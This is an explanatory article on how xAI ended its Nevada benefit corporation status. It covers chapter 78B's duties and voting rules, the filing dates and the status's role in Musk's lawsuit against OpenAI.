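# How xAI ended its Nevada benefit corporation status

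## What a Nevada benefit corporation must do, and how it can stop being one

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk formed in Nevada in March 2023. It develops Grok, a chatbot that it first offered to users of X, Musk's social media platform. xAI is a for-profit company, and in 2023 it was also a benefit corporation: it had elected to be bound by chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which adds a duty to pursue public benefit. State records show that it no longer had this status on May 9, 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for abandoning its own public mission. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the merger, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

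*Chapter 78B* of Nevada law contains all the duties that came with benefit corporation status. The Nevada Legislature added its 19 sections in 2013 and has not amended them since, so the current text is the one that bound xAI.

### Ordinary companies, benefit corporations and nonprofits

An ordinary Nevada company may pay its profits to its shareholders, and its directors must act in good faith and with a view to the interests of the corporation. Section 78.138 of the general corporation law, which the Nevada Legislature last amended in 2025, also lets directors consider and give weight to the interests of employees, suppliers, creditors, customers, the community and society. They do not have to do so, and this permission gives nobody a right to sue them for ignoring those interests. Public.Law's *NRS 78.138* contains the same permission in an older version of the text, so the rule already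 applied in 2023 and 2024.

A benefit corporation can pay dividends to its shareholders, and chapter 78B does not limit how much they earn. The Nevada Secretary of State, who registers companies, describes benefit corporations as for-profit entities that consider society and the environment in addition to their fiduciary goals. The main difference from an ordinary company is that the directors must consider interests that an ordinary board may ignore.

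A nonprofit differs from a benefit corporation in what it can do with its profits. Under chapter 82 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a nonprofit corporation cannot issue shares and generally cannot distribute profits to its members, directors or officers. It may run a profitable business and pay reasonable salaries, but it must apply the profit to its own activities. Its directors must act in good faith with a view to the corporation's interests, and they have no shareholders whose returns they must weigh. The state attorney general can ask a court to stop a nonprofit from doing business outside its stated purposes. xAI was a for-profit company both before and after it gave up its benefit status.

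The large AI developers have tried all of these forms. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, describes Google and its parent Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" hybrid, which limited investors' returns, and then to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. "Public benefit corporation" (PBC) is Delaware's name for its version of the benefit corporation. Journalists and lawyers have also used the term for xAI, although it does not appear in Nevada's statute.

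Benefit corporation status alone is weak evidence of how a company will behave. Lévesque, a law professor, concludes that all of these developers end up favoring money when it conflicts with their mission. In Nevada, many companies may have chosen the status without much thought. The law scholar Eric Amarante found that in 2014 Nevada had more than four times as many new benefit corporations as Delaware, although Delaware had about three times as many new businesses overall. He argues that the design of the Nevada Secretary of State's website inadvertently encouraged people to choose the status. No evidence connects that design to xAI's choice nine years later, but it suggests that the status takes little effort to acquire.

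### The public-benefit purpose

Every benefit corporation has the purpose of creating "general public benefit", which Section 78B.040 defines as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The impact must come from the company's business and operations, and it is assessed against a third-party standard, a set of criteria written by an independent body. When The Decoder, a technology news site, reported xAI's incorporation, it quoted the company's aim in the same words. This is the statute's standard language, which any Nevada benefit corporation could use.

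The definition is loose enough that a company could presumably do harm in one area and still meet it through larger benefits elsewhere, because it concerns society and the environment "as a whole". It doesn't mention any technology or industry, and nothing in the chapter deals with the safety of a company's products.

A company can also add a "specific public benefit" to its articles of incorporation, the founding document that it files with the state. The statute's examples include improving human health, protecting the environment and promoting the advancement of knowledge, but the list is open-ended. A specific benefit does not replace the general purpose. Under section 78B.090, a company's articles and bylaws may not limit or override chapter 78B.

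### What directors must consider

Section 78B.150 turns the purpose into a duty for the board. Before directors act, or decide not to act, they must consider the effects on:

- the shareholders
- the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers
- customers, as beneficiaries of the company's public-benefit purpose
- the community and society, including the places where the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers have offices or facilities
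- the local and global environment
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests
- the company's ability to accomplish its public-benefit purpose.

Officers have a similar duty when they have discretion over a matter that appears likely to materially affect these interests or the public benefit.

Section 78B.150 only requires directors to consider these interests. They need not rank any of them above the others unless the company has stated that it intends to prioritize a specific public benefit named in its articles. Suppose a board is deciding whether to build a plant that will raise profits and pollute a nearby town. The directors would breach their duty if they never considered the town. If they consider the pollution carefully and then approve the plant anyway, they have probably met their duty.

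In 2023, xAI's board took on an obligation to consider the public and report on the results. Press reports made the commitment sound firmer. The Information wrote that the structure allows xAI to prioritize a positive impact on society over its obligations to shareholders. The board could choose to do this, but the statute did not require it to. Ordinary Nevada directors already have much of this freedom, since section 78.138 lets them give weight to the interests of any group.

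### The annual benefit report

A benefit corporation must send every shareholder an annual benefit report. Under section 78B.170, the report must describe how the company pursued general public benefit during the year, how far it succeeded, and what hindered it. If the articles name a specific public benefit, the report must cover that as well. It must also assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard and explain why the company chose that standard.

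Section 78B.180 requires the board to add its own statement giving the directors' opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public-benefit purposes. If they think it did, they must describe how.

The company must send the report to shareholders within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year or together with any other annual report it sends them. It must also post all of its benefit reports on the public part of its website, but may leave directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information out of the posted copies. A company without a website must give a free copy of its latest report to anyone who asks. Chapter 78B does not require the company to file the report with the state, so no public office holds a copy that an outsider could check.

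The Decoder told its readers that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year. That is wrong. An outsider writes the standard, and the company may then apply the standard to itself. Section 78B.170 states outright that the assessment does not need an audit or certification by a third party. The mistake is easy to make, because the chapter does demand a lot of independence from the body behind the standard. Section 78B.080 sets these conditions:

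- The body has no material financial relationship with the company.
- Representatives of the businesses and industries concerned hold no more than a third of the seats on its governing body, and those businesses do not materially finance it.
- It has access to the necessary expertise and consults a range of interested groups, with a public comment period of at least 30 days.
- It publishes its criteria, the weight that each criterion carries, the people who control the standard, the process for revising it and the sources of its funding.

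The company must disclose any connection it has with the body that sets the standard. It must also apply the standard in the same way from year to year or explain why it has not. These rules make it harder for a company to invent a standard that flatters it. They do much less to stop it from rating itself generously, since nobody outside the company has to check the figures. The chapter does not name an approved standard, so the company chooses which one to use.

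### Who can sue

If a benefit corporation ignores these duties, the only remedy under chapter 78B is a lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. It can concern a failure to pursue the public-benefit purpose, a breach of duty by a director or officer, or a failure to deliver or post the annual benefit report. Section 78B.190 limits who may bring one:

- the company itself
- a director
- a shareholder who held at least 2 percent of a class or series of shares at the time of the conduct in question
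- a person or group that held at least 5 percent of a parent company, meaning one that owns half or more of the benefit corporation
- anyone else whom the company's articles or bylaws authorize.

Everyone on this list except the company must sue "derivatively", meaning on the company's behalf. The 2 percent test applies to a single class of shares, so a small investor in a small class can pass it while a much larger investor in the main class cannot. Customers, neighbors, competitors and employees without shares cannot sue unless the company has given them that right. The attorney general is not on the list. A member of the public who finds that a benefit report is missing from the company's website can complain, but cannot sue the company over it under this chapter.

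A plaintiff also has little to win. Neither the company nor its directors or officers owe monetary damages for failing to create public benefit. The directors and officers have no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, and Nevada's general presumption that directors act in good faith protects them here too. If a court finds that the company broke the rules without justification, it may order reimbursement of the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including legal fees. The chapter lists no other remedies. A judge could presumably order a company to publish an overdue report, but it is harder to see what order would make it have a "material positive impact on society".

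### Ending the status

A company becomes a benefit corporation by stating in its articles that it is one. Under section 78B.120, it stops being one by amending the articles to delete that statement. An existing company needs a minimum status vote to make either change, which means approval by at least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares. The articles can set a higher threshold. The same vote is required for a merger that would end the status, a sale of substantially all of the company's property outside the usual course of business, and any change in a specific public benefit.

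The minimum status vote is much harder to win than the vote on an ordinary amendment. For most amendments, according to FindLaw's text of section 78.390, the board adopts a resolution and shareholders with a majority of the voting power approve it. The minimum status vote is required in addition to that procedure. Shares that normally carry no vote get one, whatever the articles provide. Approval takes two-thirds of all the votes that a class could cast, so a shareholder who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no.

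Take an invented company with 900 common shares and 90 preferred shares. Each share counts for one vote here, although the articles normally give the preferred shares none. The board proposes to end the company's benefit status, and the vote goes like this:

| Class | Possible votes | Votes needed | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 600 | 855 | Passes |
| Preferred | 90 | 60 | 55 | Fails |

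Of the other 35 preferred votes, 20 went against the proposal and 15 were not cast. The proposal has the support of 92 percent of all shares and 73 percent of the preferred votes cast. It still fails, and the company remains a benefit corporation, because 55 votes are only 61 percent of the preferred class's 90, short of the required two-thirds. Holders of just 31 preferred shares, about 3 percent of the whole company, could block the change by not voting. But a founder who controls two-thirds of the votes in every class can meet the threshold alone, so the rule protects benefit corporation status only where ownership is divided.

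Dissenting shareholders have fewer rights when a company gives up benefit corporation status than when it adopts it. If an existing corporation amends its articles to become a benefit corporation, section 78B.110 lets a dissenting shareholder require the company to buy their shares at market value. Section 78B.120 contains no such right for shareholders who object to ending the status. An investor who bought shares because of the public-benefit commitment can vote against ending it, but has no further recourse under chapter 78B if the vote passes.

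After the vote passes, an officer signs a certificate that sets out the amendment and the vote, and files it with the Secretary of State. The change takes effect on filing, or on a later date within 90 days if the certificate specifies one. Chapter 78B then no longer applies to the company. The chapter leaves unclear whether the company must still produce a benefit report for a year that ended before the change took effect.

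Chapter 78B does not require the company to announce the change publicly or give a reason for it. There is no waiting period, and no regulator has to approve it. The certificate goes into the state's files, and anyone can order a copy for a fee.

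## What the filings show about xAI's status, 2023 to 2026

Few of xAI's state filings are freely available online, so the public record of its benefit status comes mainly from two news reports. In December 2023, The Information reported that xAI was a benefit corporation. On August 25, 2025, CNBC reported that it no longer was. The reports leave some doubt about when the status began, and neither gives the date it ended.

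### When the status began

Musk formed the company on March 9, 2023, under the legal name X.AI Corp. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business portal, shows that the state had only two documents on file on April 14 of that year, both dated March 9: the articles of incorporation and an initial list, which names a new company's officers and directors. xAI had therefore not amended its articles by mid-April. The printout does not reproduce the articles, so it does not show whether they contained the statement that makes a company a benefit corporation.

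The labels on the printout do not show whether X.AI Corp. was a benefit corporation either. The printout classes the company as a "Domestic Corporation (78)" and its articles as "For-Profit", but a benefit corporation is also a for-profit company organized under chapter 78, the general corporation law. The "Annual Report Due Date" of March 31, 2024 is the deadline for a routine state filing unrelated to the annual benefit report.

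The first known report of xAI's benefit status came nine months after the company's formation, when Becky Peterson of The Information wrote that xAI had organized as a benefit corporation "according to a late November filing with Nevada". Her story probably appeared in the last days of December 2023, because International Business Times UK's retelling, *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure*, included a social media post on the subject dated December 27.

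CNBC's account, read literally, implies that xAI had the status earlier, from March 9, 2023. The CNBC reporter Lora Kolodny wrote that Musk incorporated xAI as a public benefit corporation when he created it in 2023. 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation* quotes the passage.

Both reports could be right. A company that changes its articles can file a new version of the whole document, which would repeat any benefit statement that was already there. xAI probably had a reason to do this in late November, because it was selling shares, and a company that creates a new class of shares for investors normally has to describe it in the articles. xAI told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, that it was raising up to $1 billion. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the first sale took place on November 29. By then xAI had raised nearly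 $135 million from four investors and had a binding agreement to sell the remaining shares. Musk denied on December 6 that xAI was currently raising money, according to *Elon Musk's xAI files with the SEC to raise $1 billion* (Chandler, 2023). The Information may therefore have found the benefit statement in a document that xAI filed for its fundraising, whether the statement was new or more than eight months old.

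xAI may instead have begun as an ordinary corporation, with its shareholders adopting benefit corporation status in November through a minimum status vote. The original articles from March 2023 would show which happened, but neither they nor the November filing appears to be freely available online.

### When it ended

The evidence that the status ended comes from xAI's records, which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) obtained from Nevada. CNBC used these records to report that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation "as of May 9, 2024".

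"As of" means that the status ended no later than May 9. If xAI filed its certificate of amendment that day, the status probably ended then, because an amendment normally takes effect on filing. But May 9 could be the date of a later document that lacked the benefit statement. In that case, xAI could have given up the status at any time after the November filing.

xAI's benefit corporation status lasted at most 14 months if it began at the company's formation, and less than six months if xAI adopted it in late November 2023. In either case, xAI was a benefit corporation during all or most of its 2023 share sale.

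CNBC also reported that the benefit statement was absent from articles dated March 28, 2025, the day xAI merged with X in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. These articles may concern a different company from the first document, so they do not necessarily confirm it. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) infers from Nevada filings and press reports that the deal probably created a new holding company, with xAI and X as its two subsidiaries.

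Other documents support this. In December 2024, it was still X.AI Corp. that notified the SEC of a share sale, in xAI's *Form D* (2024). By January 2026 the parent was X.AI Holdings Corp., according to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). The agreement lists a 2023 share plan in the name of xAI Corp. and a 2025 plan in the name of xAI Holdings Corp.

The articles of March 28, 2025 may therefore be the holding company's own. If so, they show that the new parent was not a benefit corporation on that date, but not whether X.AI Corp. had given up the status. The only evidence that it had would be the May 2024 record, which none of the later documents contradicts.

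### The missing benefit report

No annual benefit report from xAI has come to light, although CNBC described regular public disclosures as part of what the company had committed to. Given the dates, at most one report was clearly due, and even that depends on some assumptions. The lack of reports is therefore only limited evidence that xAI ignored its obligations from the start.

xAI's fiscal year in 2023 was probably the calendar year. The SEC's entry for xAI, which dates from December 2024, gives December 31 as the end of its fiscal year, and companies rarely change their fiscal year. If so, the 120-day limit would have made the 2023 report due by April 29, 2024, ten days before the May 9 date in the state records. A report for 2024 would not have been due until 2025, long after the status had ended.

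The second assumption is that xAI was still a benefit corporation on April 29. If it had already given up the status, for example in March, it is unclear whether it still owed a report for 2023.

The deadline is also somewhat flexible, because a company can send out its benefit report with its other annual report. If xAI planned to send out its annual accounts in June, it could argue that the benefit report was not yet late on May 9.

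xAI may also have written a report and sent it only to its shareholders, who had no obligation to publish it. That would have met the duty to deliver the report but not the duty to post it. Or xAI may have posted a report briefly and removed it after the status ended. There is no sign that either happened, and xAI did not answer CNBC's requests for comment.

xAI probably never produced a benefit report. Whether this broke the law depends on the exact day the status ended, which the certificate of amendment would show. A report would have covered less than ten months of xAI's existence if the company had the status from the beginning, or about five weeks if it adopted the status in late November.

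### Who knew about the change

xAI does not appear to have announced that it was giving up its benefit status. More than 15 months passed between May 9, 2024 and CNBC's report. In the meantime, journalists went on describing xAI as a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) did so on May 5, 2025, almost a year after the date in the records, in an article about OpenAI's plans to adopt the same form. Court papers in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI repeated the description too.

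xAI did not hide the change in any legal sense, since the amendment was in a public file. In practice few people order a private company's articles without a reason to suspect that something in them has changed.

If xAI held the minimum status vote that the law required, the holders of most of its shares must have agreed. The number of people involved is unknown. Musk could have carried the vote alone if he held two-thirds of each class, but this seems unlikely for any class that xAI had created for outside investors. TaxProf Blog cites reports that he owned more than half of xAI by 2026, but that is little evidence of how each class was divided two years earlier.

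The 2026 merger agreement lists nine classes and series of shares in X.AI Holdings Corp., three of common stock and six of preferred. A company with that structure would need nine separate approvals to end its benefit status. X.AI Corp. presumably had far fewer classes and series in the spring of 2024, because several of the preferred series seem to come from later funding rounds. The vote was therefore easier to win then than it would have been after more investors arrived.

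### The 2024 fundraising

xAI was taking on new investors just as its benefit corporation status ended. On April 28, 2024, The Decoder (2024) relayed a TechCrunch report that xAI expected to close a $6 billion funding round within weeks. The round valued the company at $18 billion before the new money. On May 26, xAI announced that it had raised the $6 billion, which brought its value to $24 billion, Malay Mail (2024) reported. The new investors, who included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, had thus bought about a quarter of the company. xAI said it would spend the money on launching its first products, on infrastructure and on research.

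May 9 falls between the two reports. The announcement came 17 days later, but the date the investors received their shares is not public. If the status ended before that date, they had no vote on the change and bought into an ordinary corporation. If some of them already held the new "Series B" shares, the change needed approval by two-thirds of the votes in that series.

xAI may have dropped the status to please these investors, but the timing does not prove it. xAI had already sold shares as a benefit corporation in 2023, although for much smaller sums, so the status did not make fundraising impossible. xAI would also have needed to amend its articles to create the Series B shares, and it could have removed the benefit statement in the same filing. That would explain why the change happened in May, but not why xAI wanted it.

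The change also came while Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was under way and just after the probable deadline for xAI's first benefit report. The timing is therefore consistent both with xAI wanting to avoid the report and with investors being responsible for the change. Board minutes, the notice that shareholders received before the vote or the terms of the funding round could distinguish between these explanations, but none of them is public.

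### The merger with SpaceX and the current company

xAI has changed its legal form again since the merger with X. On January 31, 2026, SpaceX and X.AI Holdings Corp. signed an agreement under which SpaceX would take over the whole group. Musk signed for xAI as its president. By this time xAI's board had only one member, who approved the deal and recommended it to the shareholders.

The agreement set out two mergers, one immediately after the other. In the first, a temporary subsidiary of SpaceX merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which became wholly owned by SpaceX. Most xAI shares were each converted into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, while employees and other service providers could choose cash for some of theirs. In the second, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into another SpaceX subsidiary, a Nevada limited liability company (LLC), and ceased to exist as a corporation. The agreement named the surviving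 company X.AI Holdings LLC.

Both mergers were due to close on February 2. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the same date for the acquisition. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*, CNBC obtained Nevada filings that list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings, the owner that runs it.

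The deal apparently needed no minimum status vote, since X.AI Holdings Corp. was not a benefit corporation. X.AI Holdings LLC would have to become a corporation before it could become a benefit corporation under chapter 78B, because an LLC has articles of organization instead of articles of incorporation.

The July 2026 name change to SpaceXAI was, as Moon described it, a rebranding, which does not by itself change a company's legal name or form. According to the available documents, the business behind Grok belongs to X.AI Holdings LLC, a Nevada company that SpaceX wholly owns. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. What happened to the original X.AI Corp. is less clear. TaxProf Blog assumes that xAI's operating company continued as a subsidiary of the holding company, but it describes much of the deal's structure as inference.

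## The status in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million by his own count, and left its board in February 2018. His lawsuit accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of winning his support for a charity and then turning it into a business. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) called the case "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed". He alleged that Altman had promised him a nonprofit that would focus on safety, share its technology openly and put humanity ahead of shareholders. Instead, he said, Altman and Microsoft, a major investor, set up a network of for-profit affiliates and drained the nonprofit of its technology and staff.

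OpenAI's lawyers deny that anyone promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit forever, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). They argue that he sued to slow OpenAI's growth and help xAI.

### The lawsuit and the date of the change

xAI's benefit status ended early in this dispute, before xAI itself was a party to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Musk sues in a California state court |
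| May 9, 2024 | Nevada records show that xAI is no longer a benefit corporation |
| June 11, 2024 | Musk withdraws the state suit |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues again, in federal court |
| November 14, 2024 | xAI joins the federal suit as a plaintiff |
| April 9, 2025 | OpenAI files counterclaims against Musk and xAI |
| May 22, 2025 | Musk and xAI file a second amended complaint |
| August 25, 2025 | CNBC reports the change in xAI's status |
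| October 17, 2025 | OpenAI asks for a ruling without a trial |
| April 27, 2026 | The trial begins |
| May 18, 2026 | The jury finds that Musk sued too late |

xAI's benefit corporation status ended sometime between late November 2023 and May 9, 2024. Musk filed the state suit ten weeks before the end of that period, so xAI may have given up the status before he first sued OpenAI. The status had been gone for almost three months or longer when he filed the federal suit.

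Nothing in the public record connects the change to the lawsuit. Musk withdrew the state suit a month after May 9, but a more obvious reason for the timing is that the court was due the next day to hear the defendants' request to dismiss the case, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a later motion.

When xAI joined the federal suit, the number of claims rose from 15 to 26, and many of the new ones concerned competition. For example, xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were getting investors to promise not to fund rival AI companies. An ordinary corporation could have made the same complaint, so xAI gained no obvious legal advantage from calling itself a benefit corporation.

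### How both sides described xAI

*Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) added xAI to the case six months after the company's benefit corporation status ended, according to the Nevada records. The other plaintiffs were Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. The title page lists X.AI Corp. as "a Nevada benefit corporation", and two paragraphs call it a public benefit corporation. One of them gives a reason for xAI to sue: it wanted AI to develop safely and responsibly for "all stakeholders and society at large". This sounds like the duty of a benefit corporation's directors to consider workers, customers and society, which xAI's directors no longer had, according to the Nevada records.

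Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff signed the complaint, and Musk verified it under penalty of perjury. He declared that the facts in it were true to the best of his knowledge, information and belief, and cited his position as xAI's chief executive as one source of that knowledge. The complaint marks some allegations as resting only on "information and belief", but not its description of xAI, so Musk vouched for that description from his own knowledge.

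The description appears to have been wrong, since there is no sign that xAI readopted the status after May. A mistake in a verified complaint is not perjury unless the person verifying it knows that the statement is false. As chief executive, Musk would normally have known about the change, but no public evidence shows whether he noticed these few words in a 107-page document.

OpenAI (2025) made the same mistake in its counterclaims of April 9, describing xAI as a public benefit corporation formed under Nevada law. Press accounts of Toberoff's error don't mention this. The sentence matches the one in Musk's complaint almost word for word, including the street address, so OpenAI's lawyers probably copied it.

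OpenAI probably did not know about the change at that point, because it had good reason to mention it. The change would have supported its accusation that Musk was building a competitor "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". It would also have helped OpenAI defend its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which Musk was trying to stop, because his own company had given up the Nevada version of that form.

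*Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) repeated all three descriptions of xAI on May 22, more than a year after the date in the Nevada records. According to a footnote, the court had allowed substantive changes to only three claims, so the lawyers carried over almost everything else from the November version. This explains why the descriptions were repeated in 2025, but not why the original statement was made in 2024.

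No correction from either side has come to light. OpenAI moved for summary judgment in October 2025, less than eight weeks after CNBC's report. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The heavily redacted public version of the motion describes xAI only as the artificial intelligence company that Musk controls. OpenAI's lawyers did not correct their earlier description there or use the change in xAI's status against Musk.

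The change would have added little to that motion. The motion dealt with four claims, all Musk's own, and the arguments depended on his dealings with OpenAI. The issues were whether his donations had created a charitable trust that he could enforce, whether Altman and Brockman had misled him in 2017, and whether he had sued in time. xAI's legal form did not help answer any of these questions.

### Musk's testimony on for-profit AI

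Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. That left two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, compared Musk's companies with OpenAI during cross-examination. Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI are all for-profit businesses, reported Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. He also acknowledged that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models.

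A day earlier, Savitt had asked whether operating an AI company for profit is a safety risk. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has this risk too. He went further about OpenAI, saying that it could not be safe because it sought to make a profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Taken literally, that would mean xAI could not be safe either, even when it was a benefit corporation, since benefit corporations also seek profits.

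Musk responded to the comparison by saying that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to converting a nonprofit into one. "You just can't steal a charity," he said, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. He accepted that a charity may have a for-profit arm that supports it, but told the jury that it "can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). He also saw no problem with outside investment in OpenAI as long as a real cap limited the returns. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to develop advanced AI, Musk replied that he had already created OpenAI and asked why he would create another.

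Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed to the same tension while the jury was out of the room. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted an expert witness to discuss the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The judge refused to allow it because the trial was not about AI safety. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she said it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology".

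No official transcript of the trial appears to be freely available, and no press account found so far mentions anyone asking Musk about xAI's former status. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the simpler point that xAI is for-profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Sarah Eddy, in her closing argument, asked the jurors why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit if he believed that advanced AI belonged in a nonprofit, open-source company. That argument did not depend on whether xAI had ever been a benefit corporation. Mentioning the dropped status would also have meant telling the jury that Musk's company had once accepted a duty to the public.

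### The charge of hypocrisy

Musk asked the courts to hold OpenAI, a rival, to its public mission while his own company, xAI, gave up its formal one. In his August 2024 complaint, he objected that a full conversion would shield OpenAI from public oversight and from the financial disclosures that nonprofits must make. By then, xAI had freed itself from the duty to publish an annual benefit report. The two disclosures cover different information, but in both cases the public stood to lose a source that the law had required.

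Musk's distinction between running a for-profit company and converting a charity is a good reply to much of this. OpenAI raised tax-deductible donations from people who received no shares, and the law ties a charity's assets to its charitable purposes. xAI raised money from investors who hoped to earn a return. Nevada law allowed xAI's shareholders to end the benefit status by a minimum status vote, and no donor had funded a public mission that the vote ended. A person can consistently believe that a charity must keep its promises to donors and that a company may change its articles with its shareholders' consent.

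OpenAI denies that it converted a charity. Its nonprofit still exists and, according to OpenAI, still controls the for-profit business. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation in 2025. This is Delaware's version of the corporate form that xAI had given up.

Musk also did not explain in his reply why xAI stopped being a benefit corporation. He explained why it may seek profits, but it could have done so while remaining a benefit corporation. He was speaking about for-profit companies in general, and there is no public record of him explaining xAI's change, so applying his testimony to that decision is an inference.

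Musk's earlier dealings with OpenAI further complicate his position. In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that he wanted control of a new for-profit company in 2017 and had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register one in Delaware that September. The company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., was a public benefit corporation. The other founders refused to accept a company that Musk would dominate. If the account is accurate, Musk was familiar with this legal form long before xAI existed and considered it suitable for developing advanced AI.

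At trial, Savitt also produced an email from Zilis to Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, about ways to restructure OpenAI. One option was "Roll everything into a B corp", probably meaning a benefit corporation, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. Molo told the jury that Musk had never opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. The B corp plan seems closer than such a subsidiary to the kind of conversion that Musk now condemns, but the email shows only that people around him discussed it.

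Savitt also raised a February 2025 offer by Musk and several for-profit investors to buy OpenAI's assets, and implied that the buyers would have run them as a business. The offer fits poorly with Musk's concern for OpenAI's mission, but it is easier to reconcile with his objection to "stealing" a charity, because the buyers would have had to pay for the assets.

The charge of hypocrisy is therefore weak as a legal comparison but more persuasive as a criticism of Musk's priorities. He testified that the pursuit of profit makes AI less safe, yet xAI gave up a duty to weigh the public interest against profit. Keeping the status might have made little difference to safety, though, because the duty only required xAI to consider the public interest.

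The criticism is strongest for the court papers. In November 2024, xAI presented itself in them as a benefit corporation suing for the good of society, at least six months after it had stopped being one. Musk's distinction between charities and companies does not rebut this criticism.

### The verdict

The nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk wrote on social media that he planned to appeal.

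Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. He filed on August 5, 2024, so a claim with a two-year limit was too late if he had reason to sue before August 2022, and one with a three-year limit was too late if he had reason to sue before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had known enough by 2019 at the latest. In March of that year, Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Both cutoff dates fall before March 2023, when Musk formed xAI, so xAI's benefit status had no bearing on whether he had sued in time, which was the question that decided the case.

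## What losing the status changed in xAI's accountability

When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, its directors no longer had to consider the public, the company no longer had to produce an annual benefit report, and the special lawsuit under chapter 78B was no longer available. Observers disagree about how much these measures mattered. LASST, the nonprofit that obtained the Nevada records, objects to how xAI adopted and dropped the status. Law professor Michal Barzuza told CNBC that the status brings few obligations and that Nevada makes companies hard to sue.

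### Two views of the loss

Vivian Dong and Tyler Whitmer of LASST argue that xAI adopted the label when it helped publicity and dropped it without telling the public. This criticism holds even if the status was nearly impossible to enforce in court. Customers, job applicants and journalists have no right to sue under chapter 78B, so they can only hold a benefit corporation to its promise by criticizing it or dealing with someone else. They can't do that if they don't know the company has withdrawn the promise. For more than 15 months, almost nobody outside xAI seems to have known it had dropped the status, and xAI's court papers continued to describe it as a benefit corporation.

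The claim about publicity has less support. The first known report of the status came from a journalist who had found a state filing, not from an xAI announcement. xAI's clearest public use of the label was in its November 2024 complaint against OpenAI, after the status had ended.

Barzuza's point about lawsuits follows from section 78.138, which applies to every Nevada corporation. Under subsection 7, in Public.Law's text, a director or officer owes damages to the company, its shareholders or its creditors only if the plaintiff meets two conditions. The plaintiff must overcome the presumption that the director or officer acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and must prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A company can choose to accept stricter liability in its articles.

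In *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient To Prove Liability In Nevada*, the law firm Allen Matkins describes a 2025 ruling that shows how high this bar is. A plaintiff sued the chief executive of Airborne Wireless Network on the company's behalf. The federal judge wrote that a jury might find the executive "unreasonable or careless", but that this would not be enough to prove liability. In a 2012 article on Nevada as a "liability-free jurisdiction", Barzuza made the broader argument that the state competes for companies by offering their managers more protection than Delaware does.

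The same test applied to xAI's directors while it was a benefit corporation, because chapter 78B leaves the general corporation law in force where the two do not conflict. If a benefit corporation's board carelessly failed to consider a new plant's effects on a nearby town, a large enough shareholder could bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, but the directors would probably owe no damages.

If the status demanded so little, it is harder to explain why xAI ended it. Someone at xAI may have thought the status had a drawback, or the company may simply have deleted the statement while amending its articles for the 2024 funding round.

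### Directors' duties before and after

| | Benefit corporation | Ordinary Nevada corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the community and the environment | Directors must consider them | Directors may consider them |
| Annual benefit report | Goes to shareholders and on the website | None |
| Lawsuit over public benefit | Open to the company, its directors, large shareholders and a few others | None |
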